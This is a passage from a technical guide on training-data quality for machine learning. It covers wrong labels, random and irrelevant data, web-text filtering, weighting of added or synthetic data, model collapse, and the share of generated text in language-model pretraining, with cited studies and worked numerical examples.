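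Automatic corrections are less reliable than automatic flags. The test from Li and colleagues also proposes a new label. Depending on the dataset, this was the true class for between 39% and 93% of wrong labels. If people can check only some of the data, they should start with the flagged examples. But a relabelling model may make the same mistakes as the original labeller, and flagging will miss those. The team should therefore also have people check a random sample of the labels on which both models agree, and look for a common feature among any errors. Once the agency notices the phrase "full of potential", it can find every advertisement that contains it and have someone relabel them.

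Wrong labels are also worth finding and handling before training a generator. *An Empirical Study on Impact of Label Noise on Synthetic Tabular Data* (Kim, Huang and Liu, 2025) found that the more wrong labels a real table contained, the less useful the synthetic records generated from it were.

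## Uninformative data: random strings, scrambled text and irrelevant images

Random strings, product serial numbers and pictures of unrelated objects give a model hardly any information about the target task, whereas a wrong label gives it false information about a real input. Training on such uninformative data uses up training steps, adds noise to the updates and can leave less of the model's capacity (the amount of information its parameters can hold) for real examples.

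### Lost steps and noisier updates

If random strings make up half of a fixed training run, the model trains on only half as much real text. Training for twice as long makes up for this but takes twice the compute.

Random strings add noise because each training update is the average of the parameter changes computed from every example in a batch. Suppose half the batch is random strings. Once the model has learned how often each character occurs in them, their changes average out to about zero, but the individual changes are not zero. If they vary as much as the changes from real text, the useful part of the update halves while the random part stays the same size. The random part is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, so restoring the original ratio between the two parts takes a batch four times as large, containing twice as many real examples as before.

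In practice, random text can do little harm. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained language models of GPT-2's size (124 million parameters) on web text mixed with random tokens. The loss on clean text rose by 0.2% with 5% random tokens and by about 1% with 20%. They explain that random strings hardly ever begin like real text, so a model can fit both without confusing them. With 20% random tokens, accuracy on four text-classification tasks averaged 71.3%, compared with 71.2% for the clean model.

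Other kinds of random data are more dangerous. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) found in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* that random tokens can make training diverge, meaning that the loss climbs and stays high. They repeated each experiment 20 times with different random seeds, and no run on clean text diverged. When they added noise drawn from only five different tokens, a model with 540 million parameters never diverged with 30% noise in the data and always did with 70%. Deeper models diverged more easily, and one with 35 layers did so in 15% of runs with 5% noise.

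Noise drawn from the whole vocabulary caused fewer failures, which may be why Ru and colleagues saw none. Real junk often resembles the worse case, because strings such as hash codes use only digits and a few letters. QK-layernorm, a common change to the model, prevented every divergence, even at 70% noise. It rescales the vectors the model compares to compute how much each token should draw on earlier ones. Clean data still gave the lowest loss, so QK-layernorm is a fallback for teams that cannot remove the noise.

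### Competition for capacity

Junk data with a learnable pattern can use up capacity that a model needs for real data if the model is too small to learn both. Mohri and colleagues prove this for a simple linear model.

Every input is a pair of numbers, and the right answer is always a copy of the pair. In real examples, the first number is 1 or −1 and the second is 0. In junk examples, the first is 0 and the second is 1 or −1. The model multiplies the input by a matrix, whose rank is the number of independent patterns it can carry. A matrix of rank one can copy either number perfectly, but not both. These are the mean squared errors of the best possible model:

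| Share of junk | Rank | Error on real examples | Error on junk | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that always answered zero would have an error of 1. Training minimises the average error, so a rank-one model learns whichever task is more common. As the share of junk passes 50%, the rank-one model goes from performing perfectly on real examples to learning nothing about them. A rank-two model learns both tasks at any share of junk.

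In general, the error beyond unavoidable noise is the sum of the squared strengths (singular values) of the patterns left out for lack of capacity. The proof assumes unlimited data and inputs that never overlap between tasks. Junk data whose answers are pure noise contains no pattern to learn, so in this model it takes up no capacity.

Real networks are far more complicated, but some evidence points the same way. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) reports that when language models were trained on one kind of data and then another, the larger models learned the second kind through internal units that overlapped less with those used for the first.

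### A threshold for learning facts

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu et al., 2025) found a similar jump in language models. The researchers mixed invented biographies with educational web text and tested whether the models could recall facts such as a person's birth date. A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 10% to 25% of the training data, and recall began to climb only above about 30%. In a model with 410 million parameters, given four times as many biographies, recall rose from near zero when biographies made up 30% of the data to about 80% when they made up 40%.

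Longer training barely helped below the threshold. At a share of 20%, recall stayed near zero even after the models had trained on each biography hundreds of times.

The web text here was useful, but it competed for the same capacity. Gu and colleagues compare the model to someone packing a knapsack, who fills each bit of space with whatever is most valuable:

- If biographies make up a share r of the data, and a given fact comes up with probability p within them, storing one more bit of such facts lowers the average loss by r × p.
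- If the loss on web text falls with capacity M as A/M^α, storing one more bit about web text lowers the average loss by (1 − r) × αA/M^(α+1).

The gain from spending capacity on web text shrinks as the model grows, while the gain from storing facts stays the same. A small model therefore does best to spend all its capacity on web text, and the facts become worth storing only once the two gains are equal. For small shares, the critical value of r is proportional to 1/(p × M^(α+1)). Gu and colleagues predicted an exponent of 1.28 from the loss on web text and measured 1.15 in their experiments. With the measured exponent, a model twice as large can learn facts that occur a little less than half as often.

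The formula also suggests that repeating fewer facts more often would help. When Gu and colleagues discarded half of the 1.28 million biographies but kept the total amount of biographical text the same, the larger model's recall rose from near zero to 37% of all the facts, counting those in the discarded biographies. When they kept 62.5% of the biographies, recall was again near zero. Adding compact versions of the biographies, such as a line with only a name, occupation and birth date, also helps. With real Wikipedia biographies, this multiplied the number of facts learned by up to 20.

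### Junk that resembles useful text

Junk looked very harmful in an earlier study, *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024), which also used invented biographies and estimated how many bits of information about people each model stored. Without junk, models stored about one bit per parameter after seeing each fact 100 times, and two after 1,000 times.

They then added biographies of 100 million other invented people as junk, which made up seven-eighths of the training text. They trained eight times as long, so the models still saw each useful fact 100 times. Even so, the amount of useful knowledge the models stored fell by a factor of up to 20. Less training on the useful facts cannot explain this drop. Memorised junk cannot explain it either, because most of the junk biographies appeared at most once and the models learned almost nothing from them.

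The junk mainly slowed learning:

| Junk (7/8 of the text) | Times each useful fact appeared | Useful knowledge stored, relative to 100 appearances without junk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million people | 100 | as little as 1/20 |
| 100 million people | 300 | 1/3 |
| 100 million people | 1,000 | 1/1.3 |
| 1,000 people, repeated often | 100 | the same |
| 100 million people, with a tag on useful text | 100 | 1/2 |
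| 100 million people, with a tag on useful text | 300 | the same |

The tag was a special token at the start of each useful biography. It probably helped because the useful and junk biographies were otherwise identical in style. Teams can similarly put the source, such as "wikipedia.org", at the start of each document. The models learned during training, without being told, which tag marked the useful text.

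### Random and shuffled text in large models

Mohri and colleagues added junk to more realistic text, using 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They tested two kinds of junk separately. The first was random strings, made by inventing 10,000 "words" of three to eight letters and putting them in random order. The second was more web documents with their words shuffled. They trained models of different sizes for many passes over the data and measured the loss on three collections of ordinary English text.

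The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did worse with either kind of junk. The gap narrowed as models grew. With random strings, large models came close to the loss they reached on the clean sample, and adding random text equal to 20% of the web text lowered the loss slightly. Mohri and colleagues suggest that the strings discouraged memorisation or accidentally resembled natural text, which also has spaces between words of similar lengths.

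Shuffled documents helped more. At 330 million parameters, models trained with them overtook the model trained only on the clean sample after about 11 billion tokens. The exception was the model with the largest addition, eight times the size of the original sample. Its loss was still falling when training stopped at 100 billion tokens.

The shuffled documents still contained some information. They came from pages outside the original sample, and shuffling a sentence about the capital of France still leaves "France" and "Paris" close together. By 11 billion tokens, the model without junk had trained on its 670 million tokens about 16 times, so even scrambled new text could provide information that another repetition would not. The result doesn't show that shuffling new documents is better than using them intact.

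The advantage also disappeared for the first token of a document. A model can detect shuffled text after several words but not before the first one, and shuffled documents often begin with words that rarely start normal documents. Few uses of a language model depend on the first token alone, but a similar problem could arise wherever the input is too short to show which source it resembles.

### Whether to filter web text at all

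Most developers filter web text before training. The five filters in Mohri and colleagues' comparison ranged from loose to very strict:

| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Documents with at least two common English words such as "the" | 50.4% |
| Repetition | Documents without much repeated text | 45.3% |
| English | Documents that a classifier identifies as English | 28.2% |
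| RefinedWeb | Documents that pass all of these and similar tests | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | The best of RefinedWeb, according to a quality classifier, without duplicates | 2.1% |

The 15-million-parameter model never did better when trained on the unfiltered sample than when trained on the first four filtered versions. Models with 330 million parameters or more did better with the unfiltered sample than with any of the five filtered versions, given enough training. The tests used fairly high-quality English text, which should have favoured the filtered versions.

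The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, which is very little for a model with a billion parameters. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline, and the unfiltered sample still gave better results. The small size of the filtered set alone is thus unlikely to have caused the result.

False statements differ from uninformative data because a model that often reads that Copenhagen is the capital of France will learn it. Mohri and colleagues searched the crawl for documents related to exam questions in four subjects, including astronomy and medical genetics, and had a language model classify the documents. Those that supported the right answer outnumbered those that contradicted it by at least 12 to 1. The researchers chose subjects with rare keywords, so the ratio may be much lower for popular myths or disputed news.

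They also derive that a filter reduces such errors only when it removes a larger share of the wrong documents than of the right ones. Suppose 1,000 documents bear on a question, 900 of them right and 100 wrong. A filter that keeps half of the right ones and a quarter of the wrong ones raises the share of right documents from 90% to 95%. A much stricter filter that keeps 1% of the right ones and 2% of the wrong ones leaves nine right and two wrong, which lowers the share to 82%. A classifier that scores writing style may not remove wrong documents at the higher rate required.

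### How much compute it takes

The larger the collection, the more training it takes for unfiltered text to outperform RefinedWeb. For a model with a billion parameters, unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb after about one pass over a sample of 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten passes over 10 billion. For a model with 80 million parameters, it did not overtake RefinedWeb on the largest sample.

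Mohri and colleagues extrapolated to the full crawl of 240 trillion tokens in two ways, assuming either 600 training tokens per parameter or four passes over the data. Under both assumptions, they estimated that the crossing would occur near 10^30 arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far. Under the first, reaching it would require training a model with about 17 trillion parameters for about 42 passes over the crawl.

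The two estimates agree, but both use the same data, and the full crawl is 24,000 times larger than the biggest sample tested. The projection also covers only RefinedWeb, so the crossing could occur at a different point with a stricter or better filter.

Good evidence supports filtering for teams with less compute. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) compared ten passes over DCLM-Baseline with one pass over RefinedWeb, which was ten times larger, so total training was equal. DCLM-Baseline, the filtered set, gave better average results on 22 tasks at every compute budget tested. This required stronger weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small and so limits memorisation. In the largest runs, doubling it raised the score after ten passes from 0.489 to 0.523. One pass over ten times as much text of DCLM-Baseline quality scored 0.550, so fresh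 text was still better than repeated text.

RefinedWeb keeps only 13% of the tokens in Mohri and colleagues' sample, so Fang and colleagues compared strict filtering with looser filtering and did not directly test raw web text. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) tested raw text and found that one pass over it beat 32 passes over DCLM-Baseline. The paper suggests that a filter of intermediate strictness would probably beat both.

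| Study | Filtered text | Alternative | Limit on training | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | DCLM-Baseline, 10 passes | RefinedWeb, 1 pass | Fixed number of tokens | Filtered |
| *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* | DCLM-Baseline, 32 passes | Raw text, 1 pass | Few distinct tokens | Raw |
| Mohri and colleagues | Five filters, many passes | Raw text, many passes | As much training as helps | Raw, for large models |

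These results are compatible. Filtering helps when a team has more text than it has compute to train on, because each training step then uses a better document. When text is scarce and compute is plentiful, the filtered set runs out of new information sooner than the unfiltered one. Fang and colleagues expect that, with data much scarcer than compute, repeating RefinedWeb a few times would beat repeating DCLM-Baseline many times. They cite a similar recommendation from work on CLIP, an image-and-text model, to use looser filters for larger compute budgets.

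A filter can be too strict even when compute is limited. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* found that aggressive filtering made a GPT-like model worse at many tasks, perhaps because quality scores measure usefulness only roughly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that standard thresholds removed a lot of good technical writing from web text. Beam's developers now split the text by subject and filter each part differently, with no quality classifier for mathematics.

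### Meaningless sequences that help

Some meaningless text is useful to train on before noisy data. In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) generated token sequences using 1,000 small recurrent networks with random parameters. A recurrent network produces each token from the previous one and a running memory, so the sequences look like noise but contain patterns that span many tokens.

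They first trained a model with a billion parameters on 65 million of these tokens, then on web text in which random tokens had replaced up to 15% of the sequences. With up to 49% less web text, it reached the same final loss as an ordinary model. A smaller model gained almost nothing from starting with purely random tokens, or with sequences that preserved only the frequencies of runs of up to three tokens, so long-range patterns seem to matter.

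During the noisy training, ordinary models increasingly used random tokens to predict other random tokens, while models first trained on the synthetic sequences did so less and less.

Part of the benefit does not depend on noise. In a model with 160 million parameters, the synthetic start lowered the loss by 0.026 on clean text and by 0.052 when half the sequences were random. The main runs were also short, with about 1.6 billion tokens of web text for a billion parameters, whereas Fang and colleagues used 20 tokens per parameter in their largest runs. The benefit may be smaller in runs that long. The method takes little enough compute to try, but it does not justify keeping uninformative data that could be removed.

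### Irrelevant images

Irrelevant images can do more harm when a model has to label them. Semi-supervised learning uses a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. A common method is to train a classifier on the labelled images, use it to label the others, and add those it labels most confidently to the training set, along with their new labels.

Suppose the classes are birds and cats, but half of the unlabelled pictures show trucks. The classifier can only output "bird" or "cat", so every truck it accepts becomes a wrongly labelled example. If it is confident enough to accept 90% of the animals and 60% of the trucks, trucks make up 40% of the images it adds. The errors may also be systematic, with most trucks given the same label, perhaps because birds and trucks both often appear against the sky.

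In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers to recognise six kinds of animal and varied how many of the unlabelled images came from other classes. With enough irrelevant images, some semi-supervised methods did worse than training on the labelled images alone. A team should therefore remove irrelevant classes from the unlabelled set where it can identify them.

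Irrelevant images can also help if their labels keep changing. In *Open-set Label Noise Can Improve Robustness Against Inherent Label Noise* (2021), Wei, Tao and colleagues added unrelated images to training sets that already contained wrong labels, and gave the added images new random labels throughout training. They argue that trying to fit these changing labels uses up spare capacity that the network would otherwise use to memorise the wrong labels on the original images. The ships and trucks that did harm in De Silva and colleagues' experiment had fixed labels, which a network can memorise.

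## Choosing how much weight the added data get

Even after a team corrects wrong labels and removes junk, its added data usually differ from the target distribution. The team can limit the harm by giving each added example less weight in training.

### Weighted training

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, so a large added set outweighs a small real one. Weighted training instead minimises

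(1 − a) × average loss on the real data + a × average loss on the added data

where the weight a lies between 0 and 1. At a = 0 the added data have no effect, and at a = 1 the real data have none. Setting a equal to the share of added data, m/(n+m), gives ordinary training again.

In the mean-estimation example from the first section, the weighted estimate is (1 − a) times the real average plus a times the added average. Its expected squared distance from the true mean is

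a² × D² + d × [a²/m + (1 − a)²/n]

These are the values for 100 real points and 900 added ones in 10 dimensions, with D² = 0.2:

| Weight (a) | Bias term | Variance term | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (real data only) | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.081 | 0.083 |
| 0.32 | 0.020 | 0.047 | 0.068 |
| 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.028 | 0.078 |
| 0.9 (ordinary training) | 0.162 | 0.010 | 0.172 |
| 1 (added data only) | 0.200 | 0.011 | 0.211 |

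The best weight is about 0.32, at which each added point counts one-nineteenth as much as a real one. This weight cuts the error to 0.068, a third less than with the real data alone, while simply pooling the added points with the real ones raises the error to 0.172.

In Jain and colleagues' formula, the best weight is the error from the real data alone, divided by the sum of that error and the error from the added data alone. Here that is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.211). They prove that the formula also holds approximately for many other models with a fixed number of parameters, when both datasets are large and the mismatch is not too great. For those models, "error" means the excess over the lowest achievable error.

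At the best weight, the 900 added points reduce the error as much as 47 more real points would. Even an unlimited number of added points would help only as much as d/D², or 50, real points. These equivalents don't depend on how much real data a team has. An extra 47 real points help a team with 100 real points a great deal, but they reduce the error by only 0.5% for a team with 10,000.

The weight does not need to be exact. In this example, half the best weight and one and a half times the best weight each give three-quarters of the maximum gain. Above twice the best weight, the added data do harm. A low weight is therefore safer when a team is unsure, since any weight between zero and the best one is better than leaving the data out.

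A team can apply the weight either by multiplying the losses or by drawing a fraction *a* of each training batch from the added data. Both methods minimise the same loss on average.

### Why unrelated data can help

The best weight under this formula is never zero, however large the mismatch. If D² were 10 instead of 0.2, the best weight would be about 0.01 and the error would fall from 0.100 to 0.099. The gain is tiny, but it seems odd that data from an unrelated source should help at all.

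Jain and colleagues trace this to Stein's paradox. When someone estimates three or more averages at once, pulling all the estimates slightly towards an arbitrary fixed point lowers their expected total squared error. This works because random scatter tends to carry an estimate away from any given point. In the example, the true mean lies at a squared distance of 0.2 from the added data's mean, but the average of 100 real points lies at an expected squared distance of 0.3 from it, so a small pull towards that mean corrects part of the excess.

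The right size for the pull depends on D, which nobody knows in practice. For mean estimation, Stein and Willard James published a formula in 1961 that doesn't require D. It sets the weight to (d − 2)/n, divided by the squared distance between the two averages, which anyone can measure. In the example this gives a weight of about 0.26 and an average error of about 0.077, so the team gets nearly three-quarters of the possible gain. With only one or two averages to estimate, no such formula beats the plain average in every case.

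The paradox is a weak reason to collect unrelated data, because there are cheaper ways to get the same effect. Jain and colleagues simulated linear regression with 500 coefficients and 1,000 real examples. The added data followed a rule whose coefficients were at right angles to the true ones, so knowing one rule told the model nothing about the other. The added data still lowered the error, but the experiment used almost no regularisation, which is any device that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. A common form, the ridge penalty, pulls all the coefficients towards zero. In this set-up, zero is closer to the true coefficients than the unrelated rule is (a squared distance of 1, against 2). Standard formulas for large datasets give these errors:

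| Method | Error in excess of the noise |
|---|---|
| Real data only, no penalty | 1.00 |
| Unlimited unrelated data at the best weight | 0.56 |
| Real data only, best ridge penalty | 0.41 |

Once the ridge penalty is well tuned, the unrelated data add nothing. A fair test of added data therefore needs a baseline with well-tuned regularisation.

### Predicting the best weight from smaller runs

Most models have no exact formula for the error, so Jain and colleagues propose an approximate scaling law:

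excess error ≈ a² × S∞ + [a² × (S(m) − S∞)^(1/β) + (1 − a)² × R(n)^(1/β)]^β

- R(n) is the excess error after training on n real examples alone.
- S(m) is the excess error on real test data after training on m added examples alone.
- S∞ is the value that S(m) approaches as m grows without limit.
- β describes how fast more data reduce the error, with R(n) falling in proportion to 1/n^β.

With β = 1, this is the mean-estimation formula. To use the law, a team would:

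1. Train on several amounts of real data, and fit a curve to the errors to estimate β and the lowest achievable error.
2. Do the same with several amounts of added data, always testing on real data, to estimate S∞.
3. Put the results into the law and find the weight with the lowest predicted error, for any n and m of interest.
4. Decide how many added examples to obtain, then train with the predicted weight.

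For a small neural network that classified film reviews as positive or negative, the fits gave β = 0.37 and S∞ = 9.5 percentage points. Suppose that real reviews alone give an excess error of 10 points and added reviews alone give 12. The law then predicts a best weight of about 0.45 and an excess error of 8.4 points. The simple formula for the best weight gives almost the same weight, 10/(10 + 12), but predicts an excess error of 5.5 points, so in this case it greatly overestimates the gain.

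Both methods use the excess error, which is the total error minus the lowest achievable error. Suppose the total error is 20% with real data and 35% with added data, and the lowest achievable error is 14.5%. The excess errors are then 5.5% and 20.5%, so the simple formula gives a weight of 5.5/(5.5 + 20.5), or 0.21. Using the total errors by mistake would give 0.36, and would lose about half of the gain if β were 1.

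### How well the law worked

Jain and colleagues tested the law on four kinds of real data. In each case they trained models with many different weights and averaged ten runs. Three of the tasks were classification:

| Real data | Added data | Model | Lowest achievable error (fitted) | S∞ (fitted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | Logistic regression | 10.1% | 14.8 points |
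| IMDB film reviews | Goodreads book reviews | Logistic regression | 10.1% | 10.1 points |
| IMDB film reviews | Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | Neural network | 14.5% | 9.5 points |
| CIFAR-10 images | CIFAR-100 images | Neural network | 0.1% | 19.9 points |

The fourth task was to use the activity of 500 genes to predict how soon patients' cancer would progress, with women's records as the real data and men's as the added data.

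The law fit the measured errors well for most combinations. For film reviews, the error at the best weight fell whenever either dataset grew, while the error from ordinary training sometimes rose with more added reviews. Jain and colleagues could find a nearly optimal weight by trying several on a validation set.

In the logistic-regression fits, book reviews substituted better for IMDB film reviews than Rotten Tomatoes film reviews did. A likely reason is that the Rotten Tomatoes texts are single sentences, while IMDB reviews are much longer. So a similar subject doesn't guarantee a small mismatch.

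The labelling of the CIFAR-100 images favours the added data. CIFAR-100 shows different kinds of object from CIFAR-10, so the researchers labelled its images with a classifier trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. A model trained on fewer real images than that would gain partly from the classifier's extra ones. The comparison between the law and the measured errors also favours the law, because it used values of R(n) and S(m) measured at the same dataset sizes. It therefore tests how the error depends on the weight, but is weaker evidence about whether small runs can predict large ones. The fitted limits are also rough. For example, a lowest error of 0.1% on CIFAR-10 is implausible for a nine-layer network.

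### The error floor at a fixed share

By contrast, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025) found in *Strong Model Collapse* that if a fixed share of the training data follows a wrong labelling rule, test error eventually stops falling, however much data the team collects. "Model collapse" has several meanings. Here it means this failure to improve with more data, which doesn't require repeated training on model output.

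Like Li and Zou, they analysed linear regression with conditional shift but no covariate shift. The quality of the added data is c², the average squared difference between the answers that the real and added labelling rules give for the same input. It plays the same part as D² in mean estimation. With d coefficients, N examples in total, a share p of added data and label noise of variance σ², the error in excess of the noise is roughly

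σ² × d/N + p² × c²

when N is much larger than d. The first term falls as N grows and the second stays put. For smaller datasets there is a further term, because a mixture of two rules looks to the model like extra label noise. That term disappears as the data grow.

The same floor appears in the mean-estimation example. Suppose 10% of the data are always added points, with D² = 0.2 and 10 dimensions as before. The error from pooling is 0.002 + 10/N. If the team threw the added points away, it would have 0.9N real points and an error of 11.1/N. Pooling is better as long as N is below about 556, and worse above that:

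| Total examples | Error, all pooled | Error, added points left out | Best weight | Error at best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1020 | 0.1111 | 0.085 | 0.1017 |
| 556 | 0.0200 | 0.0200 | 0.050 | 0.0190 |
| 5,000 | 0.0040 | 0.0022 | 0.010 | 0.0022 |
| 50,000 | 0.0022 | 0.0002 | 0.001 | 0.0002 |

Dohmatob and colleagues stress that a share as small as one in 1,000 can cause collapse. This is true in the limit of infinite data, but the effect may be noticeable only with an enormous dataset. In the mean-estimation example, a share of one in 1,000 puts the error floor at 0.0000002, and the rest of the error falls to that level only at 50 million examples. With a share of 10%, this takes 5,000 examples. The number of examples needed is d/(p²D²), so halving the share quadruples it.

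### Why both results are right

Dohmatob and colleagues write that weighting cannot generally prevent this collapse, while Jain and colleagues prove that added data do no harm when given the best weight. The two groups hold different things fixed as the data grow.

Any fixed weight a leaves a bias of a² × D², however much data there is. The best weight, d/n divided by (d/n + D² + d/m), leaves a bias that shrinks towards zero as real data accumulate, because d/n shrinks while D² stays the same. For large datasets, the best weight is about d/(nD²) and the bias it leaves is about d²/(n²D²). With ten times as much real data, this bias falls to about a hundredth, while the error from using the real data alone falls only to a tenth.

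But the benefit also shrinks as the amount of real data grows. In the last column of the table, the error at 5,000 real examples is only 1% below the error without the added points. If a team tunes the weight and then keeps it while collecting ten times as much real data, the added data may start to increase the error. In the example, the best weight for 500 real points with plenty of added data is about 0.09. Keeping that weight at 5,000 real points gives an error of about 0.0033, compared with 0.0020 for the real data alone.

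Shidani and colleagues also found that the best ratio of synthetic to real data falls as real data accumulate. In the more flexible kind of regression they studied, the best number of synthetic examples keeps growing, but only about sixfold for a tenfold increase in real data. They derived this rate from an upper limit on the error, so the exact rate is less certain than the fall in the ratio. In mean estimation, the best number to pool instead levels off at d/(2D²), or 25 in the example.

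### Evidence from neural networks

Dohmatob and colleagues trained two-layer networks on MNIST's handwritten digits to test whether the floor exists beyond linear regression. The networks did clearly worse with synthetic data in the mixture, and the damage disappeared only as the synthetic share approached zero.

The researchers also trained GPT-2 models on short stories for small children. Mixtral, a larger language model, wrote the "real" stories. A small GPT-2 model trained on these stories then wrote the synthetic ones from the same prompts. Finally, they trained new models on mixtures that were 0.1% to 100% synthetic.

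Even moderate shares of synthetic text made the loss fall more slowly as the number of training tokens grew. Dohmatob and colleagues expect the loss to level off eventually, or to fall only very slowly, but in their experiment it had not yet reached a clear floor. The experiment therefore supports the claim that synthetic text is less useful than the original text, but it is weaker evidence that language models' loss has a fixed floor.

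### Model size

A larger model can make the harm worse, because it can learn the wrong rule in more detail. Dohmatob and colleagues analysed this with a simplified network in which only the last layer learns. Large networks did best when the synthetic data were good, but medium-sized networks did best when the data were poor. The error peaked when the number of learned parameters equalled the number of training examples. Beyond that point, the harm shrank as networks grew, but it did not disappear.

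Li and Zou studied a similar model, trained one example at a time. They found that the floor rises with the number of parameters and then levels off at p² times the full mismatch. A larger model also fits the real rule better, so its total error may still be lower.

Dohmatob and colleagues compared GPT-2 versions with 12, 18 and 24 layers, trained only on synthetic stories. The deeper models had lower loss on the test stories below about 10 billion tokens, but higher loss above about 30 billion. This fits the idea that larger models copy a generator's faults more closely, but these runs don't show how model size matters when the synthetic share is small.

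### Weighting in deep networks

De Silva and colleagues weighted the added data in image tasks where unweighted out-of-distribution data had first lowered and then raised the error. They used a validation set of target images to find the best weight for each quantity of added data. With these weights, the error no longer rose on any of the three pairs of datasets they tested. The best weight was very small but never zero.

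Giving the two average losses equal weight (a = 0.5) was enough to prevent the harm when the real images were photographs and the added ones were pictures in another style. For pairs of unrelated CIFAR-10 tasks, equal weights prevented the harm only when combined with data augmentation, which had not removed the harm by itself.

The blood-test example shows how much larger the error can be when ordinary training weights every patient equally. If the hospital with 100 patients adds all 1,000 outside patients with a combined weight of 0.27, the threshold's mean squared error is 0.73. With equal weights, the error is 2.21 if the hospital adds all 1,000 and 0.90 if it adds only 28.

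The share of real images in each batch also matters. If a team has 100 real images and 2,000 added ones, a random batch of 64 contains about three real images. Giving those three more weight in the loss also magnifies the chance differences between them, which makes the updates noisy. De Silva and colleagues instead filled 50% or 75% of each batch with target images, and both proportions lowered the test error. A team using this method should average the loss separately over the real and added images in each batch before applying the weights. Otherwise the batch proportions will change the effective weight.

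Byrd and Lipton raised an objection to weighting in 2019. A large network can fit every training example, so the loss on both datasets can reach zero, and the same solutions would then be best whatever the weight. De Silva and colleagues found that the weight did change their networks' test error, perhaps because the usual classification loss gets close to zero without reaching it.

Their result answers the objection only for their own training set-up. The weight affects the order in which a network learns things, which can matter less after very long training. A team can check whether the weight matters by training with two very different weights. If the test errors are the same, changing the weight is unlikely to help, and the team would do better to remove some of the added data or stop training earlier.

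### Synthetic data first, real data second

The weight can also change during training. Li and Zou compared random mixing with a two-stage schedule that uses all the synthetic data first, then all the real data. They proved that for linear regression the two-stage schedule has no error floor, even if the synthetic share stays fixed as the dataset grows. The synthetic data only determine the model's starting parameters for the second stage, and training on real data gradually erases their influence.

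In simulations with 5,000 features, the error from mixed training levelled off at a value that rose in proportion to p², while two-stage training was still improving at 50,000 examples. Li and Zou saw the same pattern in a small image classifier and a language model, using synthetic data from a trained teacher model.

The first stage helps if it leaves the model closer to the truth than it was at the start. For a model with a single coefficient, Li and Zou give the exact condition:

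δ² + σ²/M < (starting error)²

Here δ is the difference between the synthetic and true coefficients, σ² is the variance of the synthetic label noise and M is the number of synthetic examples. More synthetic examples reduce the noise term but can't reduce δ. Suppose the true price per square metre is 5 (in thousands) and the synthetic prices use 5.5, so δ² is 0.25. If an estate agency's model starts at zero, its squared starting error is 25, far above δ², and the synthetic stage helps. If it starts from last year's model, at 5.2, its squared starting error is 0.04, which is already below δ², so no number of synthetic examples will help.

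Each step on real data shrinks both the benefit and the harm of the first stage, so the schedule matters most to a team with little real data. For their main results, Li and Zou also reset the learning rate to its initial value at the start of the second stage, which speeds up forgetting. Without the reset, the floor still disappears, but more slowly.

Dohmatob and colleagues tested another remedy, in which each new model relabels the synthetic inputs for the next round of training. When half the data were synthetic, adding more data reduced the error again after five rounds, but training on the real half alone still gave lower error.

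### When the generator learned from the same real data

The formulas for the best weight assume that the added data are independent of the team's real data. This assumption fails if the team trains a generator on the real data. In mean estimation, such a generator would scatter new points around the average of the 100 real ones. Giving the new points any weight then adds noise but no information, so the best weight is zero.

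The procedure for predicting the weight would fail here. With 900 generated points, the error is 0.100 from the real data alone and 0.111 from the generated data alone. From these, the simple formula gives the generated data a weight of 0.47 and predicts an error of 0.053. The actual error at that weight is about 0.102, slightly worse than using the real data alone. Trying several weights on a separate validation set would reveal the mistake, if the set is large enough.

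Garg, Bhattacharya and Sur (2025), in *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization*, proved a similar result for linear models that fit every training example exactly. In their set-up, each input can have both a real and a synthetic label, and the model fits a weighted average of the two. The weight therefore changes the fitted model even though the training loss is always zero. When no real data are available beyond the original set, putting all the weight on the real labels gives the lowest error.

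A generator can still help if it brings information from elsewhere, such as a larger collection of images or the physical laws built into a simulator.

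## Choosing the proportion of generated text in pretraining

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token across billions or trillions of tokens. At this scale, teams usually weight generated text by setting its share of the tokens. The best share depends on the generation method, the model's size and how the team measures success.

### Rewritten pages and textbook-style documents

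A language model can rewrite web pages, for instance as encyclopedia articles or lists of questions and answers. It can also write textbook-style documents about a topic with little or no source text.

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) used the same 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite web pages and to generate textbooks. Its rewrite of a page advertising a cooling part for the Porsche 911 kept the model years, the claimed gain in cooling area and both choices of finish. For textbooks, the model turned a page into a ten-chapter outline, then wrote each chapter from the outline alone. One outline, about the Baltimore Orioles baseball team, included an overview of key injuries but named no players, so the model would have had to recall the names or invent them. The outline also mistakenly listed the Gulf Coast League as one of the team's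 training fields.

Each rewrite starts from a different web page, so a large set of rewrites keeps much of the web's range of topics and facts. A generated textbook covers one page's subject in about 5,000 tokens, compared with about 550 for a rewrite, so the generator has to add material that isn't on the page. Rewrites can also contain errors. In the question-and-answer version of the Porsche page, the question is about the cooling area of the standard part, and the answer is that it is 100% more than that of the standard part.

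### Results from over 1,000 models

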